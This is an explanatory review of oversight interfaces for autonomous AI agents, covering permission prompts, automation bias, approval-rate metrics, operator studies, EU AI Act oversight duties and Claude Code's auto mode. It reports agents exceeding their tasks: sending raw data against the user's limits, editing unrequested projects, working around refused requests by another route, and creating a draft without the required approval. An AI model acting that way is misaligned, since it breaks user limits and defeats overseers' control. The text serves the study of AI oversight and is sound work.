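# Human oversight interfaces for autonomous AI agents: what operators need, and how displayed constraints and recommendations affect approvals

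## The approval request and how a reviewer's decisions are measured

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising software that acts on someone's behalf. The supervisor, called the operator, decides in advance what the agent may do, follows its work, and refuses, changes or stops its actions when they go wrong. The oversight interface is the set of screens and controls the operator uses to see what the agent does and to intervene. One of its most common parts is the approval request, which products usually call a permission prompt. It holds the agent's next action until a person allows or denies it. An operator who decides on a single request acts as a reviewer.

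Suppose an agent reconciling supplier invoices asks to email a file, report.csv, to the company's external auditor. The agent has permission to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is not unusual. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give this request as an example that a reviewer should refuse, because the user had asked for summary totals only and the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows. To decide well, a reviewer would need to know what the user originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to send, and how the earlier steps connect the two. An ordinary approval prompt describes the pending action, often incompletely, and omits the user's original instructions and the earlier steps. The agent's log may well show that raw rows went into the file, but a reviewer who sees only the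 last step has no particular reason to check it.

### How an action comes to wait for a person

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent's language model produces only text. Some of that text is tool calls, which name an operation and its arguments, such as sending an email to a particular address with a particular attachment. A surrounding program carries out the calls. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this program the harness and count approval gates among its parts. Because the harness carries out the calls, it can hold one back after the model has chosen it and before it runs.

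OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes how an approval request works. When the model calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. It returns the pending call and a saved state of the run to the developer's application. The application asks a person or applies a policy to approve or reject the call, and the run resumes where it stopped. The application can store the state and load it later, so the wait can be long.

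Many calls never reach a human reviewer. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, a call can pass through five checks before it reaches the function that asks a person for approval: the developer's own custom checks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's general permission mode, and allow rules. The deny, ask and allow rules are standing rules, which decide in advance whether to block a kind of action, ask a person about it, or allow it. Calls that match an allow rule normally run without an approval request, so the reviewer doesn't see them, even if some are bad.

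A person can also step in at other points. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, distinguishes four forms of oversight work: setting instructions and boundaries before delegating, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its output afterwards. In the invoice case, a reviewer who approved the plan "reconcile the invoices, then send the totals to the auditor" would have made no mistake, and the file would still have gone out. Someone monitoring the agent could have caught it copying the raw rows, but only if they were looking at that moment. Someone reviewing the output would have found the problem after the auditor already had the data. Approval of the individual action comes at the last moment when a refusal still prevents the harm, but each request is an interruption. Developers often include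 it anyway. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval at run time in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they analysed as of April 2026.

### Facts, constraints and recommendations

An approval request can include information about the action, such as an email's recipient, its attachment and where the attachment's contents came from. It can also show the constraints that apply, for example that email may go only to approved recipients or that the user asked for totals only. It may also include a recommendation, which is an automated statement of which decision the reviewer should make. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows for running a program's tests contains a short description, the command and a line stating that the command requires approval. This prompt gives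 information about the action and indicates that some rule applies, but it doesn't identify the rule or recommend a decision.

Information on an approval screen can come close to being a recommendation. Hossain and colleagues built a screen that shows the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen deliberately does not call this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the user's words. Adding the label "violates your instructions" would come close to telling the reviewer to refuse. Drawing on earlier automation research, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people tend to over-rely on an aid more when it recommends specific actions than when it only supports their analysis. Results from displays that only give information are therefore weak evidence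 about displays that recommend an action, and vice versa.

A stated restriction is a limit the user expressed in words, whereas an enforced constraint is a limit that software outside the agent applies, whatever the agent decides. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions that a user writes in a prompt or in a project's instruction file shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Wang and colleagues call written policies that depend on the agent's own compliance "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

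Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and arranged the ways of enforcing a user's limits along a range. At one end are systems with no known mechanism beyond the agent's best effort. Next come checks by another AI model, then checks by ordinary code, and at the far end the user, who spots violations as they arise. The auditor request fits this last category well. Software can check the recipient against a list, and the recipient passes. But if no software checks the file's contents against "summary totals only", only the reviewer can enforce that restriction, and the reviewer may not know it.

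Enforced constraints can also be narrower than they sound. In an example from Anthropic, a rule blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, but misses the same upload written as `git -C . push`. Displaying this rule as "uploads blocked" would overstate the protection, even though the software applies the rule exactly as written.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

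The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students who used it knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. They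 put the aid's reliability at roughly 81 to 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith doesn't obviously explain their errors. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern in a medical task, where correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alert support raised them by 86.6%. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making particular mistakes much more likely, so tests of an aid have to examine the cases where it is wrong separately.

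Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the term "automation bias" applies only when the person had access to evidence against the automated cue. They call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence and strong when the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. On this definition, a reviewer who approves report.csv from a prompt showing only the file name and recipient, with no way to look further, is uninformed rather than biased. More information would remedy this, but it might do nothing for a reviewer who already has the full log open.

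Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this kind of supervision is hard. Bainbridge observed that designers who automate because they think people are unreliable still leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In the process plants and flight decks Bainbridge discussed, those tasks were monitoring the system and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop that understanding. Monitoring for rare faults is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. And if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the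 human who checks them has no clear standard to check against.

Approval requests remove some of this burden because they alert the reviewer when a decision is needed, but they don't give the reviewer an ongoing understanding of the task. A reviewer called in at the twelfth step is much like Bainbridge's operator who must act quickly and on minimum information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and adds that the reviewer is usually also the user, who is trying to get a task done while supervising the agent doing it.

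Claude Code asks by default before running commands or modifying files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar decline in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period.

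This pattern would appear if reviewers scrutinized changes less over time, but it would also appear, in part, if they correctly learned that the agents' changes were usually sound. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same, but size is a poor indicator of quality. Reviewing proposed code also differs from answering a prompt while an agent waits. More fundamentally, an overall approval rate combines requests that should have been approved with requests that should have been rejected.

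### Two approval rates, sensitivity and response bias

Experiments avoid this problem by using requests whose right answer the researchers know. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unacceptable actions that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable actions that they approve. Hossain and colleagues report both because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate simply by making reviewers reject everything, which would also stop the agent from doing anything that requires approval.

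Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, turns the pair of rates into two other numbers that separate skill from caution. Let H be the rate of yes to good cases and F the rate of yes to bad cases. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1, and a rate of 16% about −1. The underlying model supposes that each request leaves the reviewer with an impression of how acceptable it is. Impressions of good requests scatter around one average and impressions of bad requests around a lower one, with the same spread. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages. The reviewer says yes whenever an impression clears some cut-off, and the response bias, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means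 a leaning towards yes.

A hypothetical reviewer approves 95 of 100 safe requests and 40 of 100 unsafe ones. The z values of 0.95 and 0.40 are 1.645 and −0.253, so d′ is 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.90, and c is −½ × (1.645 − 0.253), or about −0.70. This reviewer tells safe requests from unsafe ones fairly well and leans strongly towards approval. The table compares this reviewer with three other hypothetical ones.

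| Reviewer | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Stricter | 83 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 1.91 | 0.00 |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Approves everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | −2.58 |

The stricter reviewer approves fewer than half as many unsafe requests as the lenient one but is practically no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A new screen that moved people from the first row to the second would look like a large safety gain, but a warning that only made them nervous could have the same effect. The change might still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm unsafe actions would do and how often they come up. Hossain and colleagues gave each participant six benign and six malicious requests, a mix that suits an experiment. If only 10 requests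 in 1,000 were unsafe, the lenient reviewer would approve 4 of them and wrongly refuse about 50 safe ones, while the stricter reviewer would approve about 2 and wrongly refuse about 168. That many refusals would give users a strong reason to turn the prompts off.

Published values of d′ and c depend partly on how researchers calculate them. The z of a rate of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. The last two rows of the table use the loglinear correction, which adds half a case to each count of approvals and one to each total. Pooling reviewers whose leanings differ usually gives a lower d′ than that of a typical individual. The sign of c depends on which response counts as a yes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the formulas to language models that refuse or answer requests and treats refusal as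 the positive response, so a low c there means a readiness to refuse. Recoding the lenient reviewer's decisions in that way leaves d′ at 1.90 and changes c to +0.70.

The same calculation applies to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines cases where a person's first decision differs from an AI recommendation, and defines H as the rate of accepting correct advice and F as the rate of accepting incorrect advice. Someone who always accepts the advice therefore has a d′ of zero, as does someone who never accepts it.

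## What operators ask for and what EU law requires

A good oversight screen should help reviewers tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, not just make them more cautious. To find information and controls that might do this, researchers have asked people who check AI systems' work. EU law separately lists what an overseer must be able to do.

### Checking an AI's grading

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three people. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychology researchers, mostly doctoral students. All twelve had graded student work before. They received 82 student answers on paper, with the points a language model had awarded, and had 20 minutes to check the grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

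Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. All four groups later judged this unworkable, and many participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. They then favoured checking a selection, such as answers with zero or full points, unusual answers, or students close to failing. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI, but said "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits".

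In a second session, each group drew its ideal screen. Faas and colleagues sorted what participants wanted into four themes, the first of which was a clear understanding of their own role. Two groups drew a single button to finish the whole task instead of an accept-or-reject choice for each test. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them, because correcting grades pulled people back into grading. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and three added reminders to take a break or to stop after a set time.

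Participants also wanted to understand the AI. Three groups included certainty scores in their drawings, three highlighted the parts of an answer that determined its grade, and one displayed the general grading policy. Some participants thought knowing so little about the system made it harder to switch from grading to overseeing.

The third theme was meaningful work, such as spotting a student the AI had wrongly failed. Groups drew progress bars for small goals and space for encouraging comments to students, although one group later removed its progress bar. Another participant would have started with the AI's least certain grades, "where they need me most". The last theme was relations with others. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors. Two other groups gave the AI a character, one a chatbot with a human name and the other a penguin that danced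 when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may meet a social need but also encourage over-reliance.

They combined these findings with a theory of good work design to produce twelve considerations for designers. Nobody tested whether the drawn screens helped people find more errors, and the participants had overseen the grading only once. The task also differs from approving an agent's actions. A grading screen can do without an accept button because a grade can stand unless someone objects, but an action held for approval can't run until someone approves it. A screen's layout and buttons affect what people take their job to be, and this finding is the most likely to carry over. A prompt that shows a command with an "allow" button may lead a reviewer to check the command without considering the task it belongs to.

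### How programmers answer permission requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who face such prompts at work. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries between June and August 2026, 14 of whom used AI assistants daily. They then based a survey on the interview findings. Of the 115 practitioners who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented. Participants also reported their own behavior, and nobody checked their answers against logs.

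Practitioners judged a request by its risk, scope and fit with the task. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly bounded access. Most were less willing when a request involved deletion (69.2%) or fit the task poorly (67.3%). Most respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), and most would never grant it administrator rights (56.1%).

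Read-only access is riskier than these answers suggest. In the invoice case, the later email breached the user's instructions because the agent had accessed the raw rows. A reviewer who looks closely only at writes could miss a read that makes a later action a breach.

Attention followed a similar pattern, with 76.6% of respondents looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges and 63.6% at unexpected requests. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. When Salerno and colleagues asked about attention in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people called themselves attentive but did not say they read the requests carefully.

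Some interviewees approved requests in a rush because of deadlines. One, with three hours to deliver, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Others pointed to the number of requests, or said that clicking every ten seconds cancels out the time the agent saves. A third of respondents had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could set a permanent rule based on requests a person approved out of habit when tired.

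When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Nearly half wanted to see what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the folders the agent had visited and the files it had read. Another wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, which is close to a display of enforced constraints.

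Of the same people, 42.1% sometimes stopped reading the agent's displayed reasoning partway or skipped it because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend making important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easy to find, instead of simply showing more.

They also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and how. Interviewees distinguished between deleting a file they could restore and making a permanent change to a system. One relied on backups and on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Under this proposal, actions that are hard to reverse would carry stronger warnings or need a second confirmation. Emailing report.csv would be one such action, since the sender can't reliably take back a delivered email.

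Two incidents point to needs that an ordinary allow-or-deny prompt doesn't meet. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, which went beyond the task but broke no enforced constraint. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest giving operators separate options for refusing a single action, such as reading a password file, and for ruling out any approach that needs the password.

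### From seeing a problem to stopping it

Interface improvements can fail because they address the wrong weakness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for locating the weakness. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, divides oversight into monitoring and intervention and gives conditions for each.

Monitoring requires that the relevant information be available in time and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. In the invoice case, the screen must show that the attachment contains raw rows, and the reviewer must notice this and recognise that it conflicts with "summary totals only". Salerno's hurried programmers often fail to notice the relevant information, and adding another line to the prompt could make this worse.

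To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, including having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and the action must be feasible at that moment. For example, a reviewer who understands the problem still cannot stop an email that has already been sent.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, oversight of the whole system over weeks, and checks on legal and contractual compliance. If one reviewer keeps refusing the same kind of bad request, someone with access to the aggregate record should change the agent or its rules. They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template helps designers find gaps in an oversight plan,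 but they did not measure whether overseers then prevented more harm.

### Whether overseeing erodes the ability to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point about fading skills to critical judgement. A person who supervises an agent has fewer reasons to look for evidence or question a result, and so approves more quickly and catches fewer errors.

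They add that if developers train models on user approvals, hasty approvals could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more hasty approvals.

Little of the evidence for lost skill concerns agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, a 1995 experiment on automation, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot. Their evidence on boredom includes a study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. For agents, they rely on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a workshop paper by Catalan and colleagues on software engineers' engagement with coding agents, a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. As Mitchell and colleagues report them, these sources describe people who disengage or take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, but don't show that the same people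 used to be better at overseeing.

The evidence that attention fades is somewhat stronger. A third of Salerno's respondents reported becoming less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* found that approval rates rose with experience, though this may partly be because reviewers learned that the code was good. But a reviewer who has stopped reading requests may still be able to judge them well when made to read them. Rest or fewer prompts might restore that reviewer's attention, while a reviewer who has lost the skill of judging requests would need practice.

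Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but finding out whether people's abilities decline in the meantime would require repeated tests of the same overseers.

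Their proposals address both attention and skill:

- Interfaces could ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask at high-stakes moments what assumption an approval rests on.
- An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, while software checks whatever needs no human judgement.
- Organisations could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
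- Overseers could take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Organisations could give oversight to people who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving the output.

Some of these proposals fit agents better than others. Reviewing changes in a batch works for file edits that are not yet in use, but it comes too late for payments or emails unless the software holds them until the review. Separating the overseer from the beneficiary is difficult when the agent's user is both. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better.

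### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes meeting some of these needs a legal duty. Its oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to high-risk systems. Providers, who develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including through suitable interface tools. Providers must also supply the systems to deployers, the organisations that use them, in a form that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

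*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, collects practical measures related to the same abilities. It explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so following its advice does not by itself mean a deployer has complied with the Act.

**Understanding limits.** Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The EDPS recommends confidence scores and training that includes examples of the system failing. The workshop participants also asked for information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

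The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this as an attempt to "de-bias" oversight through law. Awareness is a modest target, since it did not stop the students in Skitka's study from following most of their aid's wrong directions.

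The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can lead an operator to accept a decision hastily. It suggests that auditors examine whether operators should judge a case before seeing the system's assessment. It also recommends awareness checkpoints, which are short tasks that make operators re-engage. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them.

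**Interpreting output.** Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available. The EDPS advises using plain language and a manageable amount of information, without simplifying so much that operators lose necessary detail. It supports explanations but describes how they can backfire. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

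**Overriding.** Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Providing an override button does not ensure that overseers can use it in practice. The EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but who had heavy workloads and little guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Act separately addresses part of this problem by requiring deployers to give overseers competence, training, authority and support.

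**Stopping.** Overseers must be able to intervene or interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The EDPS adds that the interface should give a person control early enough to react. If an agent is halfway through moving files or money, ending the program may not be enough to reach a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

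None of the five abilities mentions a user's instructions for a particular task or the permission rules in force during it. A provider could explain an agent's general weaknesses and supply a stop button without telling the reviewer of report.csv about the "summary totals only" restriction. Whether that would count as effective oversight depends on how authorities and courts read the article's general requirement.

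These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amended *Article 113* moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these areas. For AI built into regulated products, the Portuguese law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the start date. The oversight wording has not changed since adoption, according to a reference copy of *Article 14* checked against the official consolidated text.

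An agent that screens job applicants would therefore probably have to meet these requirements from December 2027, while one that only reconciles invoices or edits code would usually not have to.

### Which decision each need serves

A feature that operators ask for may not improve their decisions. Practitioners want fuller records, yet many skip the ones they have. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Only tests with known right answers, such as those that measure how many bad permission requests reviewers catch, can show whether a feature helps. The table lists what each feature would have to improve.

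| Need | Decision it serves | Source of the need |
|---|---|---|
| A clear role and a way to sort cases | Which outputs to check, and when to stop checking | Faas and colleagues |
| The system's known weaknesses and its confidence | Where to look most closely | Faas and colleagues; EDPS |
| The resources an action uses, and its fit with the task | Whether to approve this request | Salerno and colleagues |
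| Whether and how an action can be undone | Whether to approve now or first demand a backup or second check | Salerno and colleagues |
| Finer limits on folders, tools and projects | What to allow without asking again | Salerno and colleagues |
| A way to rule out a whole approach | What the agent may try after a refusal | Salerno and colleagues |
| A lasting log of commands and accessed resources | Whether to accept finished work, reverse it or investigate | Salerno and colleagues |
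| Authority, enough time and a working stop control | Whether to override or halt the system | Gaube and colleagues; European Commission |
| Breaks and practice without AI | Whether a person is still fit to review | Mitchell and colleagues |

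## Permission prompts in coding agents: what they show and what reviewers catch

A coding agent's permission prompt usually shows the command the agent is about to run, on one line, and asks whether to allow it. Some products show less, and some show much more. The table lists the displays that Wang and colleagues found in their May 2026 survey and what the reviewer still has to work out with each.

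| What the prompt shows | Where it appears | What the reviewer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Only a question, such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Almost everything |
| The raw command | Claude Code | What the command will do and why the agent wants it |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions | Whether the risk is worth taking for this task |
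| A preview of file changes | Claude Code, for file edits; Devin, for finished code | Whether the changes are right, and what happens outside those files |
| A plan | Devin | Whether the later steps will follow the plan |
| A summary that opens into detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Whether the detail is worth opening |

Coding agents mostly show more detail for the decisions that come up less often. A preview of file changes, called a diff, lists the lines an edit would add or remove. A plan usually appears once, before the work begins. Most everyday prompts are for single commands, which can do nearly anything the user's own account can do, and the reviewer usually sees only the command's text.

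The available replies matter too. Most products let the reviewer allow or deny an action and save the answer, so one click can settle many later requests. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer correct the action before approving it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt for a shell command can include the reply "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and stops most further prompts in that session.

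Prompts also have to appear when the settings require them. For a July 2026 survey, Michael and Roesner read about proposed agents and tested five commercial ones. The commercial products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic review that users could barely see or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set the permission for writing Gmail drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A user who trusted the constraint displayed in the Gmail setting would take the absence of a prompt to mean that Claude had done nothing requiring approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

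### Commands that hide their effects

The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. Many projects use a file of that name for installation, so the request looks routine. But the prompt shows only the file's name, so it would look the same whether the code installed the project, deleted the user's documents or sent a password to a stranger. To judge the request, a reviewer would have to read the file and any other code it calls.

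*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without prompts.) The reports cover 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. In 158 reports somebody had suffered actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage.

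The researchers traced each report to failures by the model, the surrounding program or the user, often to more than one. User review was a factor in 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, approval was automatic, typically because the user had turned the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. At least six reports involved both, since the two figures add up to 111.

A prompt can also hide an action's effect by showing too much code. In one example from the study, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and searched the file for the old and new words. One of the reply options was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". `sed -i` is a general command for editing files in place, so a user who picked this option to change one word would also approve later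 edits they had not seen.

The reports can't show how often review fails, because people post about damage and have little reason to post about a bad command they refused. Prompts might not have prevented the harm in the 80 automatic cases, since a person might have approved those actions anyway. The cases with uninformative prompts show why asking people to pay more attention has limits. When a prompt shows only `python3 setup.py`, even an attentive reviewer can't judge the command without looking elsewhere.

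As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of commands instead of the commands. They built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. After a command runs, the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks before any command opens a sensitive file, and names the file. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area for the user to reject. These results concern what agents notice and don't establish that people who read a list of effects refuse the right ones. The holding area also covers only files, so an email to an auditor would still need approval in advance.

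### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how well reviewers catch dangerous commands, because it counts safe and dangerous commands together. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

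The contrast with plans shows that Claude Code's users, as a group, don't agree to everything put in front of them. But rejecting a plan is different from denying a permission prompt, because the user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells Claude what to change. Many of the rejections may therefore be requests for revision. Developers also seem to intervene more often over the direction of the work than over danger, and a plan makes a wrong approach easy to see. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

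Other differences could contribute to the gap. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, while prompts can interrupt other work dozens of times. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful. And a plan that includes the step "run the setup script" shows no more of setup.py than a prompt does. To find out whether people catch more dangers in plans, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step into plans and prompts and count the refusals.

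The 97% figure also excludes prompts that users had chosen not to see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command beginning with `python` or the name of a similar program, which in effect allows almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The Decoder reported earlier Anthropic usage data showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

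Developers' accounts suggest that inattention explains at least part of the high approval rate. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For each kind of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% against 67%, a gap that chance could easily explain). Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what agents did.

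Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may itself lead to problems that people then know about, so this doesn't mean that warnings make people careless, but it suggests that a general warning about risk would be a weak remedy.

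Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions. Like the practitioners' accounts of rushing because of deadlines, these answers are self-reports from volunteers and paid panel members, who may not know how closely they read.

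### An automated check in the reviewer's place

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. It introduced auto mode in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), when Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The current version starts in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so most users now see a permission prompt only in special cases.

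Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, then allows most file reading and most edits inside the project without further checks. A second AI model, the classifier, evaluates most of the rest, including shell commands and network access. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, because either could contain text that persuades it to approve.

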